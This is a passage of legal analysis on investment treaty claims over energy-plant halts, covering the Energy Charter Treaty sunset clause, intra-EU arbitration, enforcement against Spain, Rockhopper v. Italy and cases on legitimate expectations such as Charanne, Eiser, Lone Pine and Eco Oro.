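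States that left before the reform remain bound by the old text throughout the sunset period. If the provisional rules stay in place, a Turkish company that has owned a gas plant in Greece since 2020 will lose its protection in 2035. If the plant were in Germany, the company would keep its protection until December 2043, on terms more favourable to investors. For existing fossil-fuel plants, Germany might have reduced its exposure sooner by staying. Leaving did more to limit claims over new investments, since it ended protection for all of them, including wind and solar farms.

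### Why EU law rejects claims between EU countries

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled against such arbitrations in *Achmea* (2018), which concerned a Dutch insurer's claim against Slovakia under a treaty between the two countries. EU states have promised not to settle disputes about the EU treaties outside the EU's own system. A national court can refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, but an investment tribunal cannot, so it might apply EU law in a way that no EU court could correct.

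In *Komstroy* (2021), the court extended this reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, ruling that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between an EU state and an investor from another EU state. Critics call this part of the judgment a side remark because the case was between Moldova and a Ukrainian company, neither of them from the EU, but the court meant it as a general rule.

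German law lets a party ask a court, before the tribunal is formed, whether an arbitration is admissible. The Netherlands used this procedure against RWE and Uniper over their coal claims, and Germany used it against an Irish wind developer. In July 2023 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the states, finding the arbitrations inadmissible. It accepted that an ICSID tribunal normally decides on its own jurisdiction, but held that EU law takes priority between EU countries. The rulings do not bind ICSID, but they leave an investor with little hope of collecting an award in Germany.

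All EU states except Hungary then drew up an agreement stating that the treaty "cannot and never could" support such claims. Its text accompanies the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025). The agreement also declares that the sunset clause has no effect on arbitration between EU investors and EU states, but it does not affect awards that states have already paid and can no longer have annulled. The states signed it on 18 February 2026, and it took effect on 25 June. By September, Sweden, Germany, France and Bulgaria had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

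### Why tribunals hear them anyway

Most tribunals have kept jurisdiction since *Komstroy*, as Steptoe notes. Vattenfall's tribunal also kept jurisdiction in 2018, after *Achmea*. The best-known exception is *Green Power v. Spain* (2022), where the arbitrators gave EU law more weight because the arbitration had its legal seat in Stockholm.

The main reason is that arbitrators take their authority from the treaty, which requires them to decide disputes under its own terms and international law. The old text has no exception for claims by investors from one EU member against another. It also provides that a later agreement between some treaty members cannot take away rights more favourable to the investor. Investors can also argue that the members would hardly have needed to add an exception in the reform if the old treaty already contained one.

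The EU states reply that the parties to a treaty are entitled to say what it means. But the 2026 agreement is weaker evidence of what the treaty meant in 1994 because only some of the members signed it, and many of those were defending claims. It does bind the states that ratify it, and tribunals may give it more weight than they gave the 2024 political declaration that preceded it, though it is too recent to tell.

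### Collecting the money outside the EU

An EU investor that wins an award cannot enforce it inside the EU, so creditors have gone to courts outside it. Most of these cases are against Spain, which cut the subsidies it had used to attract investors in renewable energy.

A creditor seeking to enforce an award in the United States must first show that the courts have jurisdiction over the foreign state. In *NextEra v. Spain*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an arbitration exception to state immunity gives them jurisdiction, as Mondaq's *Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in the Post-NextEra Era* explains. The US government told the Supreme Court that this ruling was "incorrect" but unlikely to affect the outcome, according to Mealey's *United States Says High Court Need Not Review Intra-EU Arbitration Against Spain* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal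 on 29 June 2026. By October, US courts had entered 13 judgments against Spain, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Spain is still contesting enforcement with arguments drawn from the US government's brief, as Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports.

The UK Supreme Court similarly held in March 2026 that Spain, by joining the ICSID Convention, had accepted that British courts could register awards against it (A&O Shearman's *No shield for sovereigns*). Australia's High Court had ruled the same way in 2023. Both decisions concern only the recognition of an award, so the creditor must still find assets it can seize.

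Many creditors would rather sell an award at a discount than spend years looking for assets, but an English ruling has made such sales harder. Two investors won an award of about €30 million against Spain in 2019 and transferred it in 2024 to Blasket, a fund that was pursuing Spain in several countries. On 2 November 2026 the Court of Appeal held that Blasket could not enforce the award (WilmerHale, *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced*, 2026). The court reasoned that a treaty gives rights only to investors who meet its conditions, and that they cannot transfer those rights without the state's consent. The original investors can still enforce the award. US courts have been more accommodating to Blasket, so for now a buyer would pay mainly for the chance of collecting there.

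Spain had 27 unpaid awards worth €1.75 billion in October 2026, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). Investors from outside the EU have trouble collecting too. The Japanese company Eurus won an award against Spain, and a US judge has entered judgment on it for more than €106 million, again in Blasket's favour (Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*). An estimator should therefore discount any claim against a state that refuses to pay, and more heavily if the claimant comes from the EU.

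### Does the treaty make energy policy too expensive?

Campaigners say the treaty makes governments pay for climate policy, and CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) calls it a weapon of the fossil-fuel industry. Its examples include the oil company Klesch, which is claiming at least €175 million from the EU, Germany and Denmark over windfall taxes, and ExxonMobil, which is suing the Netherlands over the end of gas production in Groningen. IISD's *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) is more careful, saying that states can face claims over new climate measures long after they have left.

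The concern that the treaty raises the cost of climate policy is reasonable, but the unpaid awards against Spain show that it also protects renewable energy. Those investors invested in solar and wind farms because Spain had promised to support them. If states can withdraw such promises without paying compensation, investors will ask for higher returns on future clean power projects. The treaty's effect on the cost of climate policy therefore depends on whether a government is closing old plants or trying to attract investment in new ones.

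Investors also argue that leaving cannot undo consent a state has already given. In a US Supreme Court brief included in Transnational Dispute Management's *Kingdom of Spain v Blasket Renewable Investments LLC et al* (2026), some of Spain's creditors wrote that Spain had agreed to arbitrate and could not use EU law "to renege". Spain answered that a court should decide for itself whether a valid arbitration agreement ever existed. On the sunset clause alone, the investors have the stronger case, because every member accepted its 20-year term when joining and companies could take that into account when they invested.

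A state might try to escape the sunset clause by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally since 1994. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Sunset clause* explains that international law allows this only in exceptional cases, where the change has radically transformed the state's obligations. That would be hard to argue for climate policy, because the treaty's preamble mentions the UN climate convention. CAN Europe wants governments to neutralise the clause together. The EU states have tried to do so among themselves, but their agreement expressly preserves other treaty members' rights, so they would need a separate deal with countries such as Japan and Switzerland.

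### Who can sue over a halt ordered today

The table covers halts ordered in December 2026. It shows only whether a tribunal could hear the claim, and the investor would still have to prove a breach.

| Owner's home country | State ordering the halt | Can the owner bring a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Switzerland, Türkiye or another non-EU member | an EU state that has left, such as Germany, France or Spain | yes, if it invested before the exit |
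| Japan, Switzerland, Türkiye or another non-EU member | an EU state still in, such as Greece, Austria or Sweden | yes, except for most fossil-fuel investments made since 3 September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | an EU state | yes, if it invested before either country left |
| an EU state | the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Türkiye | yes, if it invested before either country left |
| an EU state | another EU state | a tribunal may accept the claim, but EU courts will not enforce an award |
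| United States, Canada or China | any member or former member | only through a subsidiary that the treaty protects |

If an EU state halts a plant owned by a company from another EU state, the company will usually do better to begin its claim in the courts of the state that halted the plant, as Uniper eventually had to in the Netherlands. Transferring the plant to a Swiss subsidiary after the halt would probably not help, because tribunals generally reject claims by investors who restructure once a dispute has begun.

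An estimator should also look for other treaties between the investor's home country and the host country, because leaving the Energy Charter Treaty does not end them. Litasco cited both the Energy Charter Treaty and one of these other treaties in its claim against Bulgaria.

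## Telling expropriation from regulation in Italy's drilling ban

Italy's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on 1 January 2016, four weeks before it refused to let the British company Rockhopper produce oil off its Adriatic coast. Ciarb's *Case note* explains that the treaty's sunset clause still protected the company's 2014 investment, so a tribunal could hear its claim. The arbitrators had to decide whether Italy had expropriated the investment or only regulated it. In 2022 they ruled that Italy had expropriated it and awarded Rockhopper about €190 million plus interest. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 because of one arbitrator's undisclosed past, and the case is now before a new tribunal.

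### Where tribunals draw the line

Tribunals usually start with the size of the loss when deciding whether a halt was an indirect expropriation. A fall in profits is not enough, but losing effective control of the investment can be. A ban with no end date can qualify, while a short moratorium rarely does because the investment recovers most of its value afterwards.

A state may not have to compensate even a total and permanent loss if it was using its police powers, but tribunals have stated that defence differently.

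The version of the test in *Methanex v. United States* (2005) favours governments. Under it, a non-discriminatory regulation that serves a public purpose and follows due process is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. Methanex, which made an ingredient of the gasoline additive that California banned, had received no such promise.

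In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a tobacco company challenged two anti-smoking rules. One allowed only one variety of each cigarette brand, which forced the company to withdraw seven of its thirteen varieties. The other reserved 80% of the front and back of each pack for health warnings. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim, partly because the company's business in Uruguay was still profitable. It also held that the rules were a valid use of police powers because Uruguay had adopted them in good faith to protect public health, and they were neither discriminatory nor disproportionate. The treaty in that case did not mention police powers, so the tribunal relied on customary international law.

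The two versions of the doctrine could produce different results for the same halt, because a government that made no promises has to show that the halt was proportionate under *Philip Morris* but not under *Methanex*. In *On how the ECT fuels the fossil fuel economy*, Arcuri (2023) finds it unclear how tribunals apply the doctrine and says that when they test proportionality, they often invoke the public interest without giving it real weight.

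### The field and the three laws

The Ombrina Mare oil field lies less than seven kilometres off Abruzzo, in central Italy. According to ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025), an earlier owner gave up a production concession for the field in 2000. The company that Rockhopper later bought received an exploration permit in 2005, spent about €18 million, found oil, and applied for a new concession in December 2008.

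In June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Italy banned oil production within five nautical miles of its coast and within twelve of protected areas. Officials disagreed about pending applications. The economic development ministry thought an explorer who had found oil could legitimately expect a concession, but the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, advised in October 2011 that an exploration permit gave no right to one. In 2012 a new government widened the ban to twelve miles along the whole coast but exempted applications already pending when the 2010 ban began, partly to avoid lawsuits from permit holders. The same law raised the royalty on offshore oil from 4% to 7%.

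Rockhopper bought the applicant's parent company in August 2014 for about €36 million. By then, the environment ministry had demanded a second, more thorough environmental authorisation, and the applicant had lost a court challenge to that demand. Rockhopper's legal due diligence report mentioned the 2012 law only in connection with another project, although Ombrina Mare depended on the law's exemption.

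On 7 August 2015 the environment ministry cleared the project with conditions, and a week later Rockhopper asked the economic development ministry for the concession. Local opposition had meanwhile become a national dispute. According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation under ECT's Art. 13(1)*, ten regional councils proposed a referendum that would have ended the exemption, among other things. Parliament avoided that vote by ending the exemption in late December. On 29 January 2016 the economic development ministry refused the concession because the whole field lay inside the banned zone. Companies that already held concessions there could keep them for the life of their fields.

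### How a 15-day deadline became a right

Rockhopper's case came to depend on a 1994 decree under which the economic development ministry issues the concession within 15 days of receiving environmental clearance. Rockhopper read this to mean that the ministry had to grant the concession by 29 August 2015, four months before parliament changed the law. Italy replied that its environmental code had repealed this deadline in 2008.

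The tribunal decided the point largely on the testimony of two witnesses for Italy. Franco Terlizzese, the official in charge of the file, said that the ministry had never issued a concession within 15 days and that the real limit was 150 days from the application. Eugenio Picozza, Italy's legal expert, acknowledged the 15-day rule but thought that it no longer applied. When Rockhopper's lawyer asked how long an applicant should expect to wait, Picozza recommended "biblical patience", then suggested 30 days. The tribunal concluded that the decree was still in force. It also took the environmental clearance to show that Rockhopper had passed every necessary test and only had to supply some further documents.

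The arbitrators accepted that Rockhopper had never held a concession, but they found that from August 2015 it had a right to be granted one. They treated that right as an investment protected by the treaty. Italy's refusal to grant the concession destroyed the right completely in a single act, and the expropriation was unlawful because Italy paid no compensation.

The tribunal called this a direct expropriation, which is odd because Italy had not taken the oil field for itself or given it to anyone else. Rockhopper had argued that a series of acts added up to an indirect expropriation. Its lawyer later suggested that "direct" was a "labelling error". Arcuri thinks the label made it easier for the tribunal to dismiss Italy's police powers defence, which normally applies to indirect expropriation.

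The unlawful expropriation alone entitled Rockhopper to full compensation, so the tribunal did not decide whether Italy had also treated the company unfairly. This probably helped Rockhopper. Dupuy, the arbitrator Italy had appointed, wrote in *Individual Opinion by Professor Pierre-Marie Dupuy* that he would have rejected a claim based on the company's legitimate expectations. He joined the award because of the 15-day rule, but in his view Italian officials had never promised a concession, and Rockhopper must have known that the exemption was precarious.

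### Why the environmental defence failed

Italy based its police powers defence on the precautionary principle, which allows a state to act against a serious environmental danger before the science is certain. The tribunal accepted that this principle could explain years of delay. But it held that once the environment ministry had investigated the danger and cleared the project, Italy could not keep invoking precaution on a new ground. It thought political pressure was the more likely reason for the refusal.

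In *Rockhopper v. Italy and the Tension between ISDS and Climate Policy*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, Paolo Mazzotti objects that the project was politically controversial because of its environmental risks. He is right that a government that bans drilling because residents fear an oil spill is still acting on environmental grounds. He also criticises Italy for defending the ban only as a local environmental measure, although the Paris climate agreement had come up in the parliamentary debate.

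The environmental clearance was better evidence for Rockhopper than the politics were, because Italy could not easily say that this project had failed a safety test. But a ministry's approval of one project under existing rules does not stop parliament from adopting stricter rules for the whole coast. After Fukushima, Germany's constitutional court accepted that a parliament may become less willing to tolerate a known risk.

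Under the *Methanex* rule, Italy would have had a good defence, since the ban covered the entire coast, served a public purpose and broke no specific promise. Rockhopper could have replied that the ban spared existing producers, and that the 2012 exemption amounted to a promise to a small, identifiable group of applicants. That reply seems weaker insofar as the exemption was an ordinary statute, which a later parliament could repeal. Dupuy agreed that Italy could change its law in the public interest, and thought the only question was whether it had to pay for a right it had already created.

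### Whether Rockhopper held more than a hope

Arcuri argues that the tribunal invented a right that did not exist in Italian law. The economic development ministry still had to assess whether Rockhopper had the technical and financial capacity to run the project. It asked for more documents on 11 December 2015, more than three months after the supposed deadline. The environmental clearance was conditional, and other parties had 60 days to challenge it in court or 120 days to appeal to Italy's president. Rockhopper had published a notice of those appeal rights on 13 August, the day before it asked for the concession.

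The strongest objection to the award is that the assessment was unfinished. If the ministry had found in December that the company could not afford to clean up a spill, it would surely have been entitled to refuse, but on the tribunal's reasoning that refusal would also have taken away a right Rockhopper already held. Dupuy went further than the award and wrote that the ministry's silence had in effect granted the permit. Picozza described a different remedy for delay, in which the applicant serves a formal notice and then asks an administrative court to order the permit. If he was right, the missed deadline allowed Rockhopper to sue but did not give it a concession.

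Arcuri also asks how Dupuy could find a right to the concession when he saw no legitimate expectation of one. These findings are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because they concern different dates. Tribunals generally judge an investor's expectations by what it could know when it invested, which here was August 2014, and the alleged right arose a year later.

On balance, the critics' reading of Rockhopper's position in December 2015 is more convincing. The comparison with Allied-General also weakens the company's case, because the American owner had built a whole plant while waiting for its operating licence and still received nothing. But a treaty tribunal makes its own findings about domestic law, and no appeal court can correct them. A government planning a halt should therefore check whether its agencies have missed any statutory deadlines on pending applications, and whether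 the law sets a consequence for missing them.

### An arbitrator's undisclosed prosecution

Rockhopper had appointed the lawyer Charles Poncet to the tribunal. In the 1990s Italy had prosecuted him for fabricating evidence and aiding perjury, over legal work related to the 1982 collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano. He received two convictions and a two-year sentence, which the Milan appeal court upheld. Italy's highest court then annulled the convictions because the time limit for prosecution had expired, so he has no criminal record there. He did not disclose the prosecution when he became an arbitrator in the case against Italy.

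According to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*, the annulment committee found that ICSID's rules required the arbitrator Poncet to disclose that Italy had prosecuted him, and that he had deliberately left this out. It found that a reasonable observer could doubt that he would judge a case against Italy independently. The committee rejected Italy's separate argument that he lacked high moral character. It also held that Italy had not lost its right to object, even though its own courts had tried him, because a party has no duty to investigate an arbitrator's past.

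On 2 June 2025 the committee annulled the whole award because it found that the tribunal had not been properly constituted, so it did not decide Italy's other main objections. Italy had complained that the arbitrators based liability on a theory neither side had argued and valued the field by a method the parties had not discussed.

The committee annulled the award without ruling on whether the drilling ban was an expropriation. The annulment is also no reason to think that a tribunal without Poncet would have ruled for Italy, because Italy's own appointee had joined the unanimous award. Still, the award no longer has legal force, and future claimants can cite it only for whatever persuasive value its reasoning has.

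### The second case

Rockhopper resubmitted the dispute, and ICSID registered it in September 2025. Meg Kinnear, a former Secretary-General of ICSID, chairs the new tribunal, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*. Since nothing remains of the first award, the new arbitrators can reconsider both the right to a concession and the claim of unfair treatment. This time, Italy will have a full opportunity to answer the theory of direct expropriation. It may also repeat its objection, rejected by the first tribunal in 2019 and again in 2021, that EU law bars the claim. The United Kingdom was still an EU member when Rockhopper first filed, but has since left.

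IISD expects the result to be a key indicator of how tribunals treat bans on oil and gas extraction. But other governments will learn little from the ruling if the tribunal again relies on the 15-day deadline, because few bans will involve a similar rule. A decision on police powers would be far more useful to them.

Other investors have had less success under the same treaty. Ascent Resources' *ICSID Tribunal issues Final Award* reports that in July 2026 a tribunal accepted jurisdiction over the company's case against Slovenia but dismissed every claim. Ascent and its subsidiary had to pay Slovenia €3 million towards its costs.

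Rockhopper had passed much of its risk to others before the annulment. In 2022 it announced that a specialist funder had paid all the costs of the arbitration on a no-win, no-fee basis, and that Rockhopper expected to keep about 80% of the award. It later sold part of its interest in the award to an investment fund, for money up front and a further payment if the award survived. In October 2024, six months after the annulment hearing, it bought insurance against losing. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) puts the insurance payout at €31 million, not much less than the company had paid for the Italian business in 2014. A state that wins an annulment may therefore face an investor with enough money to bring a new claim.

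## What an investor was entitled to expect

The first Rockhopper tribunal did not decide whether Italy had treated the company unfairly. Many owners of halted projects have a better chance with a claim for fair and equitable treatment, which does not require a near-total loss. These disputes are mostly about legitimate expectations, meaning what the investor could reasonably rely on when it committed its money. Tribunals agree that states may change their laws but disagree about how far an investor can rely on a law that no one promised to keep.

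### When a partial loss is enough

The two investors in *Charanne v. Spain* (2016) held shares in a company with 34 solar plants. They said Spain's 2010 cuts to renewable-energy support had lowered the return from 9.41% to 8.48% at one group of plants and from 7.36% to 6.72% at another. The tribunal rejected their expropriation claim because they still held their shares and the company was making a profit. It also considered whether the cuts were fair by asking whether Spain had acted unreasonably, disproportionately or against the public interest.

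In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017), the investors won on their fair treatment claim alone. They still owned their shares in three working solar plants, and the tribunal saw no need to decide whether Spain had expropriated their investment.

### What counts as a promise

An investor's strongest claim comes from a stability clause, usually part of a contract, in which the state agrees not to apply later changes in the law to the project. An estimator should check whom the clause protects, what kind of change it covers and how long it lasts. Spain argued in *Charanne* that arbitrators should read these clauses narrowly on all three points, and other states will probably make the same argument.

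An investor may also rely on a written assurance addressed to it. The assurance should concern the rule that later changed, and the investor must have received it before investing. In 2011 Spanish authorities confirmed that Eiser's plants qualified for the existing support scheme. Spain later described these confirmations as statements of fact, which has some merit, because an official who confirms that a plant qualifies for a tariff has not promised that the tariff will last.

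A licence shows that the state approved the project, but it is seldom a commitment to keep the rules unchanged. Spanish solar plants had to enter an official register before they could sell power at the supported price, and the *Charanne* investors argued that registration gave them an acquired right to that price. The tribunal treated registration as an administrative requirement. A licence with a fixed term and few grounds for revocation should support a stronger expectation than one that the state can cancel at will, as it could with Keystone XL.

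Tribunals differ most over what investors could expect from general laws. The *Charanne* tribunal held that a decree does not become a specific commitment just because it covers a limited group of plants. Otherwise every eligible owner would in effect have a stability clause without having negotiated one. But IISD reports that the arbitrators in *9REN v. Spain* found the benefits in Spain's 2007 decree clear and specific enough to create a legitimate expectation of a stable tariff. The decree could be read either way. Under one article, future revisions of the tariff would not affect existing plants. Investors called this a stability clause, while Spain replied that the article protected only the amount of the tariff, not the number of years or hours for which plants received it.

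The law-journal article *The scope of investors legitimate expectations under the FET standard* argues that a state should be liable if it makes a clear commitment to attract investment, even in legislation, and goes back on it after investors have reasonably relied on it. This argument is persuasive for a law that expressly protects existing plants from later changes, but less so for an ordinary licensing law, which sets out what companies may do now.

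Political statements are the weakest source of an investor's expectations. Spain promoted solar power with presentations called "The Sun Can Be Yours", which advertised high returns. The *Charanne* tribunal accepted that Spain was trying to attract investors, but it found nothing in the presentations that would allow investors to infer that the tariff would never change.

Investors also have to do their own research. The *Charanne* tribunal expected investors in a heavily regulated sector to analyse the law thoroughly before investing. Such an analysis would have turned up Spanish Supreme Court rulings from 2005 and 2006 that plant owners had no "frozen right" to unchanged support. Spain said the investors had produced only technical reports on the plants and a consultancy report written after they invested. The investors in *Eiser* had at least consulted prominent Spanish lawyers, although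 Spain pointed out that the lawyers' report mentioned earlier changes to similar rules. Legal advice helps a claim only if it considered how the law might change and gave reasons to think existing projects would be safe.

The date of the investment matters too, because a promise made afterwards cannot have persuaded anyone to invest. In *9REN*, Spain wanted the tribunal to judge the company's expectations as of the last step of the investment, which came after the deadline for qualifying under the 2007 decree. The tribunal found that 9REN had invested all at once, before the deadline.

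### Spain's two rounds of cuts

The 2007 decree offered renewable plants a guaranteed tariff and priority access to the grid. Spain later cut this support to reduce its tariff deficit, the gap between what the electricity system cost and what consumers paid for it. Both tribunals accepted that the deficit was a legitimate reason to act.

| | *Charanne* (2016) | *Eiser* (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 34 photovoltaic plants | three plants using solar heat to drive turbines |
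| Measures at issue | 2010 limits on the years and hours of support | 2013 and 2014 rules replacing the whole scheme |
| Financial effect | returns down by about a tenth, on the investors' figures | one plant's projected revenue down by 66% |
| Result | no breach | breach, €128 million awarded |

A 2010 decree ended the tariff after a plant's 25th year, and a 2011 law extended that limit to 30 years. Another 2010 measure capped the hours per year for which a plant could receive the tariff. The *Charanne* tribunal doubted that the 30-year limit cost the investors anything. Spain's experts persuaded it that the plants would not last beyond 30 years without major replacements, and 24 of the 34 land leases ran for only 25 years. The cap on hours depended on the local climate and the type of equipment, which the tribunal considered objective. Since the plants kept a guaranteed tariff and priority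 on the grid, Spain had not removed the essential features of the scheme.

Spain later abolished the old tariff and began paying existing plants according to what its officials thought an efficient plant would have cost, plus a pre-tax return of 7.398%, without considering each plant's actual costs or loans. Eiser's investors had put in about €126 million, and the companies running the plants had borrowed heavily, as Spanish regulators had expected of such projects. The tribunal found that the new rules had destroyed nearly all the value of the investment. It contrasted Spain with Hungary, which had examined every generator's accounts before capping prices and had not breached the treaty.

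The tribunals also read the Energy Charter Treaty differently. In *Charanne*, the arbitrators first looked for a specific commitment and, finding none, asked only whether Spain had acted unreasonably or disproportionately. The *Eiser* tribunal started from the treaty's reference to "stable" conditions and concluded that fair treatment includes "fundamental stability in the essential characteristics" of the rules investors had relied on, so an investor could win without a specific promise.

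The facts probably mattered more than this difference. The *Eiser* tribunal agreed that investors could not expect the rules to stay the same for decades, and it quoted the *Charanne* test with approval. The *Charanne* investors had left the 2013 rules out of their case because related companies were challenging them elsewhere, and the *Charanne* tribunal said it was not prejudging that dispute. One of its three members disagreed even about the 2010 cuts, because he thought the law in force when an investor commits its money can create legitimate expectations by itself.

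In *BayWa r.e. Renewable Energy GmbH and BayWa r.e. Asset Holding GmbH* (2025), a majority took a middle position. It held that the investors could not expect the old subsidies for the life of their plants, but that Spain had breached its duty of stability by clawing back subsidies it had already paid. A state is therefore safer if it changes only future payments.

The *Charanne* investors received nothing and had to pay Spain about €1.3 million in costs, on a claim worth less than €10 million. In Eiser's case, an ICSID committee annulled the entire award on 11 June 2020 because of an arbitrator's undisclosed ties, according to IISD's *ICSID annulment committee annuls Eiser v. Spain Award for improper constitution* (2020). The arbitrator, Stanimir Alexandrov, had worked as counsel in other cases with the Brattle Group, the consultancy that supplied the investors' experts. The International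 Bar Association's *Eiser v Spain* notes that two of those cases overlapped with this one. As with Rockhopper, the annulment did not settle the legal question.

*Eiser* looks threatening for a state that orders a halt, because a ban on operating changes a plant's legal position even more than Spain's 2013 rules did. But Spain was trying to save money, not to prevent an accident, and the tribunal objected mainly to how it treated existing plants. A government that gives those plants time to adjust, or reviews them individually, would have a better answer to the same claim.

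### Drilling permits under the St. Lawrence

Some treaties promise less than the Energy Charter Treaty. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, distinguish treaties with a broad promise of fair treatment from those that tie the promise to the minimum standard of customary international law. Customary law consists of the rules that states consistently follow because they believe they are bound by them. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments issued a binding note that tied NAFTA's promise of fair treatment to this standard.

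*Lone Pine v. Canada* shows how much an investor's nationality can matter. In June 2011 Québec banned oil and gas activities in part of the St. Lawrence River and revoked the exploration permits there without compensation. All the permit holders were Canadian, according to CQDE (2022), an environmental law group that made a submission in the case, so they could not bring a NAFTA claim against their own country. Lone Pine, an American company, claimed $103.6 million. Its Canadian subsidiary had acquired rights under a river permit through a contract with Junex, one of the permit holders.

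The company had several reasonable complaints. It planned to drill horizontally from the shore, deep below the riverbed, but neither of the two studies Québec relied on covered that section of the river. The government did not wait for a more relevant study that was under way. The bill reached the provincial assembly on 12 May and passed on 10 June.

In its *Final Award* (2022), the tribunal held that these complaints would not establish a breach of the minimum standard even if they were correct. Conduct had to be "manifestly or demonstrably arbitrary, grossly unfair, inherently unjust, or idiosyncratic". The tribunal agreed that the standard had changed since a much-cited 1926 case required outrageous treatment, but found it only somewhat less demanding. Lone Pine would have had to show that the ban was completely disconnected from the aim of protecting the river. The tribunal found that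 Québec could reasonably apply studies of other areas to this one, and it refused to redo the legislature's assessment of the evidence.

The company also said that officials had encouraged its plans in talks in 2006. The United States said in a submission as a NAFTA member that it knew of no general state practice that obliged governments not to frustrate investors' expectations. The tribunal did not need to settle that point, because the officials had said nothing specific enough to create an expectation. It also refused to rely on awards under treaties with broader protections, so an investor in a NAFTA case could not simply cite *Eiser*.

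The three arbitrators disagreed about Québec's refusal to pay. The majority noted that nobody had done any exploration work under the river permits. Québec had refunded part of the annual fees and let companies count research spending on the cancelled permits towards other permits they held. The law cancelling the permits had also passed unanimously after committee hearings.

Haigh (2022), in *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator David R. Haigh K.C.*, called the refusal "callous and unjust". The minister had said the public would not support paying oil and gas companies, and Haigh thought a unanimous vote did not make that fair. He also thought the company's spending on land was part of one exploration programme leading towards the river. That is a fair account of how exploration works, but the majority was entitled to give weight to how little had happened under the river permits themselves.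 A state that closed a finished power station without paying could not argue that little had been done.

### Mixed signals over a Colombian wetland

Canada's treaty with Colombia also ties fair treatment to the minimum standard, but the investor won there. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, had held a mining permit for the Angostura gold and silver deposits since 1994. IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) reports that the company signed a concession contract in 2007 and applied for an environmental licence in 2009. Part of the site lay in the Santurbán páramo, a high Andean wetland where Colombia later banned mining. Eco Oro claimed $696 million.

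Two different majorities decided the case in September 2021. Juliet Blanch and Philippe Sands found no expropriation, because Colombia had acted in good faith to protect the páramo and had not discriminated against foreign companies. Blanch then joined Horacio Grigera Naón in finding a breach of the minimum standard. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives complained that Colombia would have to pay for a ban that was popular and constitutionally valid.

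The second majority objected mainly to years of contradictory signals. According to the American Review of International Arbitration's *Implications of Conflicting Governmental Priorities and Treaty Language in Eco Oro*, Colombia's president had supported the mine, a Constitutional Court ruling weighed against it, and the government never settled the páramo's final boundaries. The majority held that Eco Oro could expect a predictable business environment. The treaty contained a general exception for environmental measures, but as IISD explains, the tribunal decided that Colombia could still owe compensation for measures the exception allowed.

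Sands dissented from the finding of breach. In passages quoted in Afronomicslaw's *Is the Arbitral Award in the Eco Oro v Colombia Dispute*, he wrote that the majority had in effect applied the broader promise found in other treaties, although the minimum standard "sets a much higher bar". He saw no evidence that Colombia had given a "quasi-contractual" commitment that Eco Oro could mine the whole concession. The company had never obtained the environmental licence it needed.

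On the law, Sands is closer to the *Lone Pine* tribunal, which applied an equally strict test a year later. But the facts of the two cases also differed, because Québec acted quickly and made its position clear, while Colombia left Eco Oro uncertain for years about where it could mine. A government that is still studying a danger would do well to say so publicly and consistently, and to set a date for its decision. The *Eco Oro* tribunal left the amount of damages to a later phase.

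### How newer treaties narrow the promise

Governments have tried to leave arbitrators less discretion. Some newer treaties, including the modernised Energy Charter Treaty, list the kinds of conduct that count as unfair. The trade agreement between Canada and the EU also has such a list, and adds that a tribunal may consider whether the state made a specific representation to attract the investment. The USMCA goes further by tying fair treatment to customary international law and providing that a state does not breach this standard merely by acting against an investor's expectations, even if the investor loses money as a result.

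*The false hopes and empty promises of investment treaty modernization*, a commentary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, questions whether such wording works, citing *Eco Oro* as evidence. The case shows that arbitrators can interpret a narrow promise broadly. But it is a single divided decision, and an explicit rule about expectations, such as the USMCA's, would be harder to get around than a general reference to customary international law. Restrictive treaty wording should therefore lower the estimated odds of a successful claim considerably, but not to zero.

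### Two investors and one warning

Suppose a state licenses an underground gas store for 25 years. In 2020 the energy minister tells a foreign company, Alder, in writing that the licence will run for its full term, and Alder buys half the project. In 2023 the national geological survey warns publicly that the store may cause earthquakes, and the minister announces a review of the licence. Another foreign company, Birch, buys the other half in 2024. The state revokes the licence in 2026.

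| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| What did the state promise? | a full 25-year term | nothing beyond the licence |
| Who made the promise? | the minister responsible for the licence | nobody |
| When? | before Alder invested | not applicable |
| In what words? | clear about the term, silent about new dangers | the general terms of the licence |
| Was the danger already known? | no | yes, for about a year |

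Alder can rely on the minister's letter, although the state will argue that the letter did not cover newly discovered dangers. Birch knew about the earthquakes and the review, and probably paid a lower price because of them, so it can hardly claim that it did not expect the state to revoke the licence. It can still win if the revocation was arbitrary or discriminatory.

Money that Alder spent after the warning is in much the same position as Birch's. Similarly, under German constitutional law, the utilities' protected reliance ended with the ministry's moratorium notice in March 2011.

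Suppose Alder spent €80 million before the warning and €20 million after it, while Birch spent €60 million, all after the warning. If a tribunal with jurisdiction has a 40% chance of awarding money spent before the warning and a 15% chance of awarding money spent after it, Alder's expected award is €35 million and Birch's is €9 million. Both percentages should be much lower under a treaty tied to the minimum standard of treatment.

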